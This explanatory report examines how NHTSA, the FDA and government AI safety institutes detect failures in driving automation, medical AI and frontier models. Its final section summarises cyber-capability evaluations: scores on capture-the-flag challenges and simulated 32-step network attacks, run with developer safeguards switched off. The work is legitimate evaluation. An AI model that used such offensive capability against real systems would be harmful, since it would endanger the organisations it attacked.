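The sampled cases mostly concern ordinary mechanical faults, but one finding bears directly on automation. An issue could reach the Hot Issues meeting for being "of high interest", a term nobody had defined. Officials said it might cover media attention or driver assistance. This criterion may have helped automated driving get noticed, but it makes the choice of cases depend partly on news coverage.

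### Why NHTSA closed the Autopilot case in 2017

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in June and closed it on 19 January 2017 without finding a defect. The agency considered the car to have performed as designed, because emergency braking systems of that generation were built to prevent rear-end collisions. NHTSA also calculated that the truck would have been visible for at least seven seconds, long enough for an attentive driver to react.

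The most reassuring figure in NHTSA's file was unsound. The agency reported that Teslas crashed about 40% less often after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, with airbag-deployment crashes falling from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles.

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, so missing mileage can distort it badly. Suppose two groups of cars each drive 10 million miles and have 8 crashes before an update, a rate of 0.8 per million miles, and do the same after it. If one group's earlier mileage is missing and counted as zero, but its crashes are still included, the combined rate before the update becomes 16 crashes in 10 million miles, or 1.6 per million, and the update appears to have halved the crash rate even though the rate did not change.

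Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued for NHTSA's data and published its analysis in 2019. Only 5,714 of the roughly 43,800 cars had complete mileage records, and among those the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed. The data could not show whether Autosteer raised or lowered the crash rate. The cars with complete records may have been unusual, and both calculations compared cars before and after installation without data on whether Autosteer was in use at the time.

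### Was the closure a miss?

This counts as a documented miss because NHTSA had the signal, closed the case, and later concluded that the same weakness had contributed to fatal crashes. It is less clear whether closing the case was wrong given what the agency knew in January 2017.

There are fair arguments for the agency's decision to close the case. It had one American death and a small fleet to study, and the Standing General Order did not yet exist. Tesla had tightened its warnings to inattentive drivers in September 2016. The agency also wrote that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed, and it could reopen the matter. The evidence would certainly not have justified ordering a recall.

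But NHTSA already had the central fact about the crash on file: the driver had apparently paid no attention for seven seconds or more, and the system had let him. NHTSA treated this mainly as a reason to blame the driver. In September 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, found that Autopilot's design had allowed prolonged driver disengagement in the same crash. NHTSA didn't need more crashes to see this, because its own September 2016 guidance had told manufacturers to account for foreseeable misuse and inattention.

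A lack of expertise may have been part of the problem. In February 2016, the DOT Office of Inspector General had warned that the investigating office's staff might not have enough training to identify defects. The more direct cause was that the investigators asked whether the system had worked as designed. That question is natural for a mechanical part, but it misses a design that encourages misuse.

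So the closure was a miss, though a more forgivable one than the GM ignition switch. With little effort, NHTSA could have kept the case open, demanded the missing mileage and asked other manufacturers how they kept drivers attentive. It did not question those manufacturers until the investigation it opened in August 2021.

### The 2021 investigation and its conclusion

NHTSA opened a new investigation after a series of Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, and NHTSA closed the case on 25 April 2024 with *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

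Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489. Of those, they excluded 131, four of them fatal, because they could not establish what had happened. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145 the car lost grip, for instance on a wet road.
- In 111 the driver had switched off Autosteer, apparently without meaning to, and the car left its lane.

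The strongest evidence was how long drivers had to react. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out when an attentive driver would first have seen the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of them this was five seconds or more before impact. These drivers had still passed Tesla's checks that they were engaged. After comparing rival systems, the agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with a system that did so much of the driving. It concluded that this mismatch had produced "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

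In one of the fatal crashes, in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer crossing a highway. An attentive driver would have had time to avoid it. The crash resembled the one in Florida seven years earlier.

NHTSA reached this conclusion without a reliable crash rate. Tesla receives automatic data largely from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. A damaged antenna or poor mobile coverage can keep Tesla from learning of even a severe crash. Most rivals learn of crashes mainly when customers make a claim, so they may report fewer because they hear of fewer. NHTSA instead studied how individual crashes unfolded and found that drivers were failing to notice hazards that the system had also missed. This was enough for a defect finding, but not to determine whether Autopilot causes more crashes than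 it prevents.

To compare companies' crash records, a regulator would need the miles driven with each system on, broken down by type of road. A company with 100 crashes in 500 million miles has a rate of 0.2 per million miles, while one with 20 crashes in 20 million miles has a rate of 1 per million. A regulator that ranked the two by number of crash reports alone would investigate the company with the lower rate first. Even the rates could mislead if one company's cars drove mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

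### Where the later Tesla cases stand

NHTSA opened a recall query on the day it closed the Autopilot case, to assess whether Tesla's remedy had worked. Its other investigations concern FSD or the crash reports.

The poor-visibility case is the most advanced. It became an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, after 517 days as a preliminary evaluation, and now covers about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes. According to Tesla's analysis, its updated system for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of them. NHTSA sent Tesla further questions on 2 July in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes an engineering analysis as the step that typically precedes a recall, but an engineering analysis can also end with no action.

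A preliminary evaluation opened in October 2025 concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and covers 2.88 million Tesla cars, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

In August 2025, NHTSA said that Tesla had filed some crash reports "several months or more" after the crash (Marquette, 2025, *NHTSA investigating why Tesla reported crashes late*). The maximum fine is more than $139 million, according to Claims Journal (2025).

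Tesla reported a fatal FSD crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened on 28 November 2023. The company began work on an update to the detection system the day after the report. The delay alone does not prove a violation, because the legal deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's internal data may have led the company to under-report crashes in the poor-visibility case.

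Outsiders can do little to check crash reports. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe fatal crashes that an investigation found in federal records in November, and ask how much the public can learn from those records when they are redacted.

### Cruise and the company's own account

A crash report can be misleading even when it is filed on time. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

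Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. This was the most important detail for a regulator, because another driver largely caused the initial collision, but Cruise's software moved the car afterward. The omission made the crash look like bad luck. Cruise recalled its fleet's software in November 2023. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and, in a separate criminal case, admitted to filing a false report.

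NHTSA had already opened an investigation of Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians within about two weeks of the crash, so the omission did not prevent scrutiny of the company, but no threshold or matrix can correct for a missing fact. The practical safeguard in serious cases is to obtain the video and vehicle data rather than rely on the company's written summary.

### Waymo and the school buses

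In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. Some Waymo robotaxis slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past them. Nobody had been hit, so there was no crash to report under the Standing General Order.

The evidence about Waymo's school bus incidents came from people who happened to be filming. NHTSA's first investigation, in October 2025, followed a video from Atlanta, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, recorded 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools reported six.

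Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating every affected car on 17 November 2025, and filed a recall on 10 December. But most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA identified took place after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the update, the agency opened a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate.

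Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it. A district without cameras on its buses would produce few citations no matter how the robotaxis behaved. NHTSA could require companies to search their own recordings for encounters with stopped buses, which would also show how many encounters there were, so that a violation rate could be calculated.

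Members of the public can force a decision by filing a defect petition, which NHTSA must grant or deny within 120 days. In September 2026 a petitioner sent three links to videos that allegedly show Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a review 16 days later, although nobody had reported a crash. NHTSA must decide by 21 January 2027, but the auditors found that it took 695 days to deny one earlier petition.

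### What the loss of automation staff has meant

In February 2025 the Trump administration cut jobs at NHTSA, with heavy losses in a small automation safety office that the agency had set up in 2023. The cuts raised fears that investigations of Tesla and its rivals would stall.

The public record does not show that. The defects office is separate, and it has since opened the cases on late reports, traffic violations and school buses, and upgraded the one on poor visibility. That upgrade took 517 days, more than four times the target, but preliminary evaluations were even slower in the 2018–2019 sample, long before the cuts. The damage could still be larger than it appears, since these are only the cases that NHTSA opened.

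Headcount is also a poor measure of what the agency can do. Between 2016 and 2021, the investigative divisions and two supporting ones grew from 54 people to 88, but the number of investigations they opened each year barely changed. The 2024 Autopilot finding depended on specialists in how people behave when a machine does most of the driving. Losing a few of these specialists could do more harm than losing a much larger number of general screeners.

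## Adverse-event reports and market clearance for medical AI

Manufacturers of medical devices usually need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them in the United States, so the agency has a chance to stop a faulty AI product before it reaches patients. Carmakers can sell new driving software without first getting permission from NHTSA.

The FDA reviews medical AI software and requires reports about it only if the software counts as a medical device. The manufacturer of such software normally applies for clearance and must later report certain failures. FDA staff screen these reports for signs of a wider problem.

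### Which software counts as a device

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some software out of the legal definition of a device. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a tool that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-test instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
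2. It works with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

An AI that reads X-rays therefore remains a device, while one that works from the radiologist's written report may be exempt. Software that advises patients directly can't use this exemption, because the third criterion covers only software that advises health professionals.

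The FDA loosened its interpretation on 6 January 2026 and reissued the document on 29 January. Software that gives one specific answer, instead of a list of options, still fails the third criterion. But if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency no longer intends to enforce its device requirements. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, illustrated the line for the FDA with pairs of similar tools:

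| Software | FDA's treatment |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No enforcement |
| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Regulated device |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | No enforcement |
| Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Regulated device |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | No enforcement |
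| Also analyses the image itself | Regulated device |

The 24-hour version fails the fourth criterion because a clinician in a hurry has little time to check the software's reasoning. The FDA calls the resulting over-reliance automation bias.

Critics of the previous version, from 2022, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions that were not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual that the FDA made changes of this size without seeking public comment.

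There is a good case for exempting simple risk calculators from review, since doctors have long used similar scores on paper and reviewers' time is limited. But the developer decides first whether only one answer is appropriate. Outsiders can't distinguish a tool that wrongly gives only one diagnosis from one that is right to do so, and the FDA would normally review neither. The fourth criterion is also hard to satisfy in substance, because a plain description of the training data does not let a doctor retrace how a complex model reached a particular patient's score.

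### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic supplied the model with its record software, without FDA clearance. At the time, the FDA had published only a draft of its rules on decision-support software.

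In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model caught 843 of these cases, missing 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

The Michigan team also measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63.

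Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis from when clinicians intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way can score well by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. Later work supports this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

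According to TechTarget, Epic objected that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Epic also said the researchers had not done the fine-tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model, and had chosen a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, in a sample of 11,500 patients, the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis.

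In the Michigan study, the model did flag 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients to find each one. The objection about the threshold doesn't excuse the cases the model missed, because a higher threshold would have caught even fewer. It also doesn't affect the area under the curve, which covers all thresholds.

The point about local conditions is stronger. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports values from 0.47 to 0.83 in tests elsewhere, so the Michigan result does not describe every hospital. But the variation is not reassuring, because the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on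 hospital factors*.

Epic had begun rebuilding the model in February 2021, before the study came out, and released the new version in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the old version at every site.

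The new model still produces many false alarms. When set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was available, who made up 10% to 30% of cases. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new model, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

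The FDA now considers software a device if it analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raise an alarm. The agency is not known to have acted against Epic's original model. This counts as a documented miss, because researchers reported the model's problem in 2021 and the replacement's better results confirmed it. However, nobody has shown that the model harmed patients, whose doctors were also looking for sepsis. The main cause of the miss until 2022 was that such software had no settled category. It has had one since then, but enforcement has been missing.

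### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

Most AI devices that the FDA reviews go through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer picks a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The manufacturer does not have to test the new device on patients first. A device with no suitable predicate can take the De Novo route, which requires independent evidence that it is safe and effective.

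The 510(k) procedure suits slightly improved versions of familiar instruments, but it also allows AI products onto the market through a series of small comparisons. Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University's medical school, told Reuters that manufacturers satisfy the rules by citing earlier devices that had no AI features. A manufacturer might cite an image viewer to get clearance for software that highlights suspicious areas, and that software could then be cited to clear a program that ranks patients by urgency.

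Each comparison between a new device and its predicate can be reasonable even when the total change across several devices is large. If reviewers accept devices up to 2 percentage points less accurate than their predicates, then after five such steps a device could be 10 points less accurate than the first, without any reviewer having compared the two.

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for three. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices by September 2026.

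The figure of three sounds worse than it is. More than three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, and requiring a trial with deaths as the outcome would be excessive for software that outlines an organ on a scan. Devices whose output changes a diagnosis or guides a surgeon are more worrying, and the 510(k) route can clear them on the same kind of evidence.

### Screening reports with a ratio

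After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries to which the device may have contributed, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five when the public needs urgent protection. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

No one can read hundreds of thousands of reports a year with equal care, so regulators use statistics to find unusual clusters. The basic tool is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares how often a problem appears among one product's reports with how often it appears among everyone else's:

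$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Suppose the FDA has 60 reports about one device, of which 12 describe a wrong output, and 15,000 reports about all other devices, of which 300 do:

| | Wrong output | Any other problem | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This device | $a = 12$ | $b = 48$ | 60 |
| All other devices | $c = 300$ | $d = 14{,}700$ | 15,000 |

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{12/60}{300/15{,}000} = \frac{0.20}{0.02} = 10$$

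Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed treating a combination as a signal if it has at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. Here it is about 95, so the device easily meets the criteria and someone should read the 12 reports.

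The calculation takes almost no work, yet it had a respectable yield when tested on 15 new drugs in Britain. It produced 481 signals, of which about 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17%, or about 82, needed further evaluation.

A PRR of 10 does not mean that a device is ten times as dangerous, because the formula doesn't account for how often the device is used and can't show that the device caused the problem. The PRR is also unstable when there are few reports, so the FDA's drug reviewers use a version that moves such scores closer to 1.

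In the spring of 2014, the FDA routinely used such methods for drugs but was still developing its statistical tools for devices. A later analysis of MAUDE showed that the agency could have detected fractures in the wires of an implanted defibrillator in March 2006, ten months before staff using traditional methods found the problem.

### Why AI errors escape the ratio

Device reporting suits failures like fractured wires, because a doctor can see that the part has broken. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, explain why wrong predictions are different. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the prediction wasn't necessarily wrong, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Errors show up only across many patients. If 100 people are each given an 80%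 chance and only 30 have the disease, the software is badly calibrated, but no individual doctor would know.

Doctors also have little reason to report a tool that is merely unhelpful. They learn to ignore it, and the manufacturer doesn't hear about the problem. NHTSA's risk matrix has a related weakness, since it gives lower priority to faults that an attentive driver should notice.

Reports that do arrive may be filed in the wrong category. MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and has no category for a model that has become less accurate because its patient population has changed. Suppose that, in the worked example, the people filing reports describe 10 of the 12 wrong outputs as user error. The device then has only two reports of a wrong output and its PRR falls to 1.7, so it falls below both the minimum number of cases and the minimum ratio.

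Failures that affect one group of patients are even harder to find. A cancer detector might catch 90% of cancers in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the cases, and 50% in everyone else. Its overall detection rate would be 86%, which looks fine. Detecting the disparity requires knowing each patient's group and later diagnosis, which the report form does not collect in a usable way.

Lowering the PRR threshold would not help, because the necessary information never enters the database. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report quarterly on changes in how hospitals use their devices and on how accurate the devices are in different groups. This would be more work for manufacturers, but it would collect evidence at the level where these errors become visible.

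### What studies of reports and recalls found

Three recent studies matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its safety records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cover recalls. The third study, by Babic and colleagues, covers adverse-event reports.

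| Study | Devices | Reports or recalls | Timing of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 | Not studied |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 devices recalled (6.3%), in 182 recall events | 43% of events within 12 months of clearance |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices recalled (4.8%) | Median of 458 days after authorisation |

Babic and colleagues report that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table does not seem to support a figure that high, because the four largest of its 20 product categories hold 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. The reports are still highly concentrated, since two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of them, or 63%.

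Those two products are not necessarily the worst, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Many of the complaints about the glucose monitor also described user mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described it failing to send emergency alerts to the right people. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date.

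Ren and colleagues' data show a more serious problem with relying on reports, though the paper gives it little attention. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice in any of 18 European countries. Matching by name probably missed some reports and notices. But if the figure is even roughly right, a perfect statistical screen of those databases would have given no warning of about half the recalls.

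Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for comparable devices. Reuters wrongly described this as about twice the recall rate. AI devices may have a lower overall recall rate than other 510(k) devices, as *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found for devices cleared up to July 2023.

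An early recall can mean that testing before sale was too weak or that the manufacturer noticed a problem quickly. Lee and colleagues favour the first explanation. In their data, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in the raw figures, with manufacturers recalling 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But after adjusting for other characteristics, they found only a weak link between clinical evidence and recalls.

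Hardware explains part of the difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Some recalls of "AI devices" therefore concern physical or chemical hazards unrelated to AI.

### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

A case that Reuters investigated in February 2026 shows how little adverse-event reports can settle (Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received eight reports about it in roughly its first three years on the market. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added a machine-learning feature that identifies parts of the anatomy and plans a path between two points. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and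 adverse events.

At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where the system allegedly gave the wrong location for an instrument. Two patients who had strokes are suing. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" connecting the system or its AI to any injury.

The yearly number of reports rose roughly ninefold, but a regulator can't tell whether the device became less safe without knowing how many operations were performed before and after the change. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would not make up for the missing operation counts, because it compares the mix of reported problems, not their number. If reports of every kind had risen by the same proportion, the ratio would have stayed the same.

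So TruDi is not yet a documented case of the FDA missing a problem. The FDA had a signal that deserved a closer look, and its parent department would not discuss possible compliance matters with Reuters. The agency was also losing people who could have examined the software. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main unit for assessing such devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025.

### How Britain's approach differs

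Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) leaves the clearance of most devices to others. Private organisations that it approves assess the riskier ones, and manufacturers certify the lowest-risk class themselves. British law has no direct equivalent of the four-part American exemption, so a sepsis alarm like Epic's would probably have counted as a device from the start. But counting as a device does not guarantee close scrutiny, especially for software in the lowest class.

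The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which supplied the data for Evans and colleagues' work on drugs, also accepts reports about devices from patients and professionals. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to actively collect data on how their devices perform in use. They must report statistically significant increases in incidents as well as individual serious incidents. Including increases suits AI better than reporting only single events, but it still depends on someone recognising each wrong prediction as an incident and counting it.

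The FDA is also considering changes, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI after they go on sale (FDA, 2026). ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, plans to work with the agency on tracking AI devices in hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, is looking for hospitals to help develop the tracking method. He advises buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

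## Model testing by government safety institutes

Most signals in the earlier cases came from companies, customers or people who happened to be filming. A government safety institute can produce its own signals by testing a model, sometimes before the developer releases it. Its staff choose which models to test and which dangers to look for, so they may learn nothing about dangers outside those choices.

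### How the institutes choose models and risks

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability, and that training compute was one way to identify them. It admitted that this "could miss other systems that may pose risk". A legal compute threshold has the same weakness, but an institute can correct its own method without waiting for a legislature. AISI's publications list for October 2026 includes a study of specialised protein models whose weights anyone can download.

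AISI looked for four kinds of problem: misuse (mainly chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, the ability to act without human oversight, and weak safeguards. It chose them for their potential to cause severe harm and for the expertise that a government can add, for instance on national security. It tested in tiers:

1. Light tests are automated. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
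2. Standard tests follow if the light ones suggest a worrying increase over earlier models. Staff spend another one to two weeks trying by hand to draw out the model's abilities.
3. Elevated tests follow a large jump or a worrying result in the second tier. Outside experts attack the model, and researchers may measure how much it helps people with a dangerous task. This can take several weeks.

Testing models in tiers saves effort, but a model that does poorly in the light tests never reaches the experts, even if it has the capability being tested. AISI called it an open question under what conditions the light tests produce such false negatives.

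The American centre did most of its published work under its former name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, the standards agency that houses it, describes it on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial systems. How the centre chooses models is easier to infer from its reports, several of which cover the leading Chinese model at the time.

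In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called this an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". That November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable model from a Chinese developer. In July 2026 it reported in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

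Anyone can download these models, so CAISI does not need the developer's consent to test them. Choosing models this way is defensible, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied its weights. Lutnick's language is a reason to read the comparisons carefully, though the later reports don't look like mere promotion. For example, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI had released only six months earlier.

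### What the voluntary agreements provide

To test closed models, both institutes depend on voluntary agreements with companies. AISI has announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, Microsoft. CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI the same month. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web notes that the American arrangement has no legal basis.

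The agreements can give testers more access than customers get. AISI can have a developer's cyber safeguards switched off, which lets it measure what the underlying model can do. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Fortune, 2026).

### AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its ability to find security flaws. AISI had early access. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI had run the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so it could compare the model directly with its predecessors.

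The first tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system to find a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI then tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of the ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

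Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once given network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, and planned to add defences to its own tests.

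This is a careful reading of a small sample. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but one success would have been enough to support the conclusion.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their test results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

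One was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target, on any task, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

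The testers also used "The Last Ones", with the same limit of 100 million tokens that AISI had set in April:

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, as of July | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

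On this test Kimi K3 was roughly level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. But CAISI had already rated GLM-5.2 as similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, although GLM-5.2 completed five fewer steps. An official's estimate of how far behind Chinese models are will therefore depend on the test.

CAISI combines results from many tests into one score. Every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves half the tasks, a model rated 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91%. Kimi K3's score was less certain than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone.

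The institutes' main conclusion was that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the most recent frontier models. This is true of ability but understates the practical risk, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal could use the abilities in the table as they stand. The institutes also reported this, but they made no recommendation about it and had no power to delay the release of the weights.

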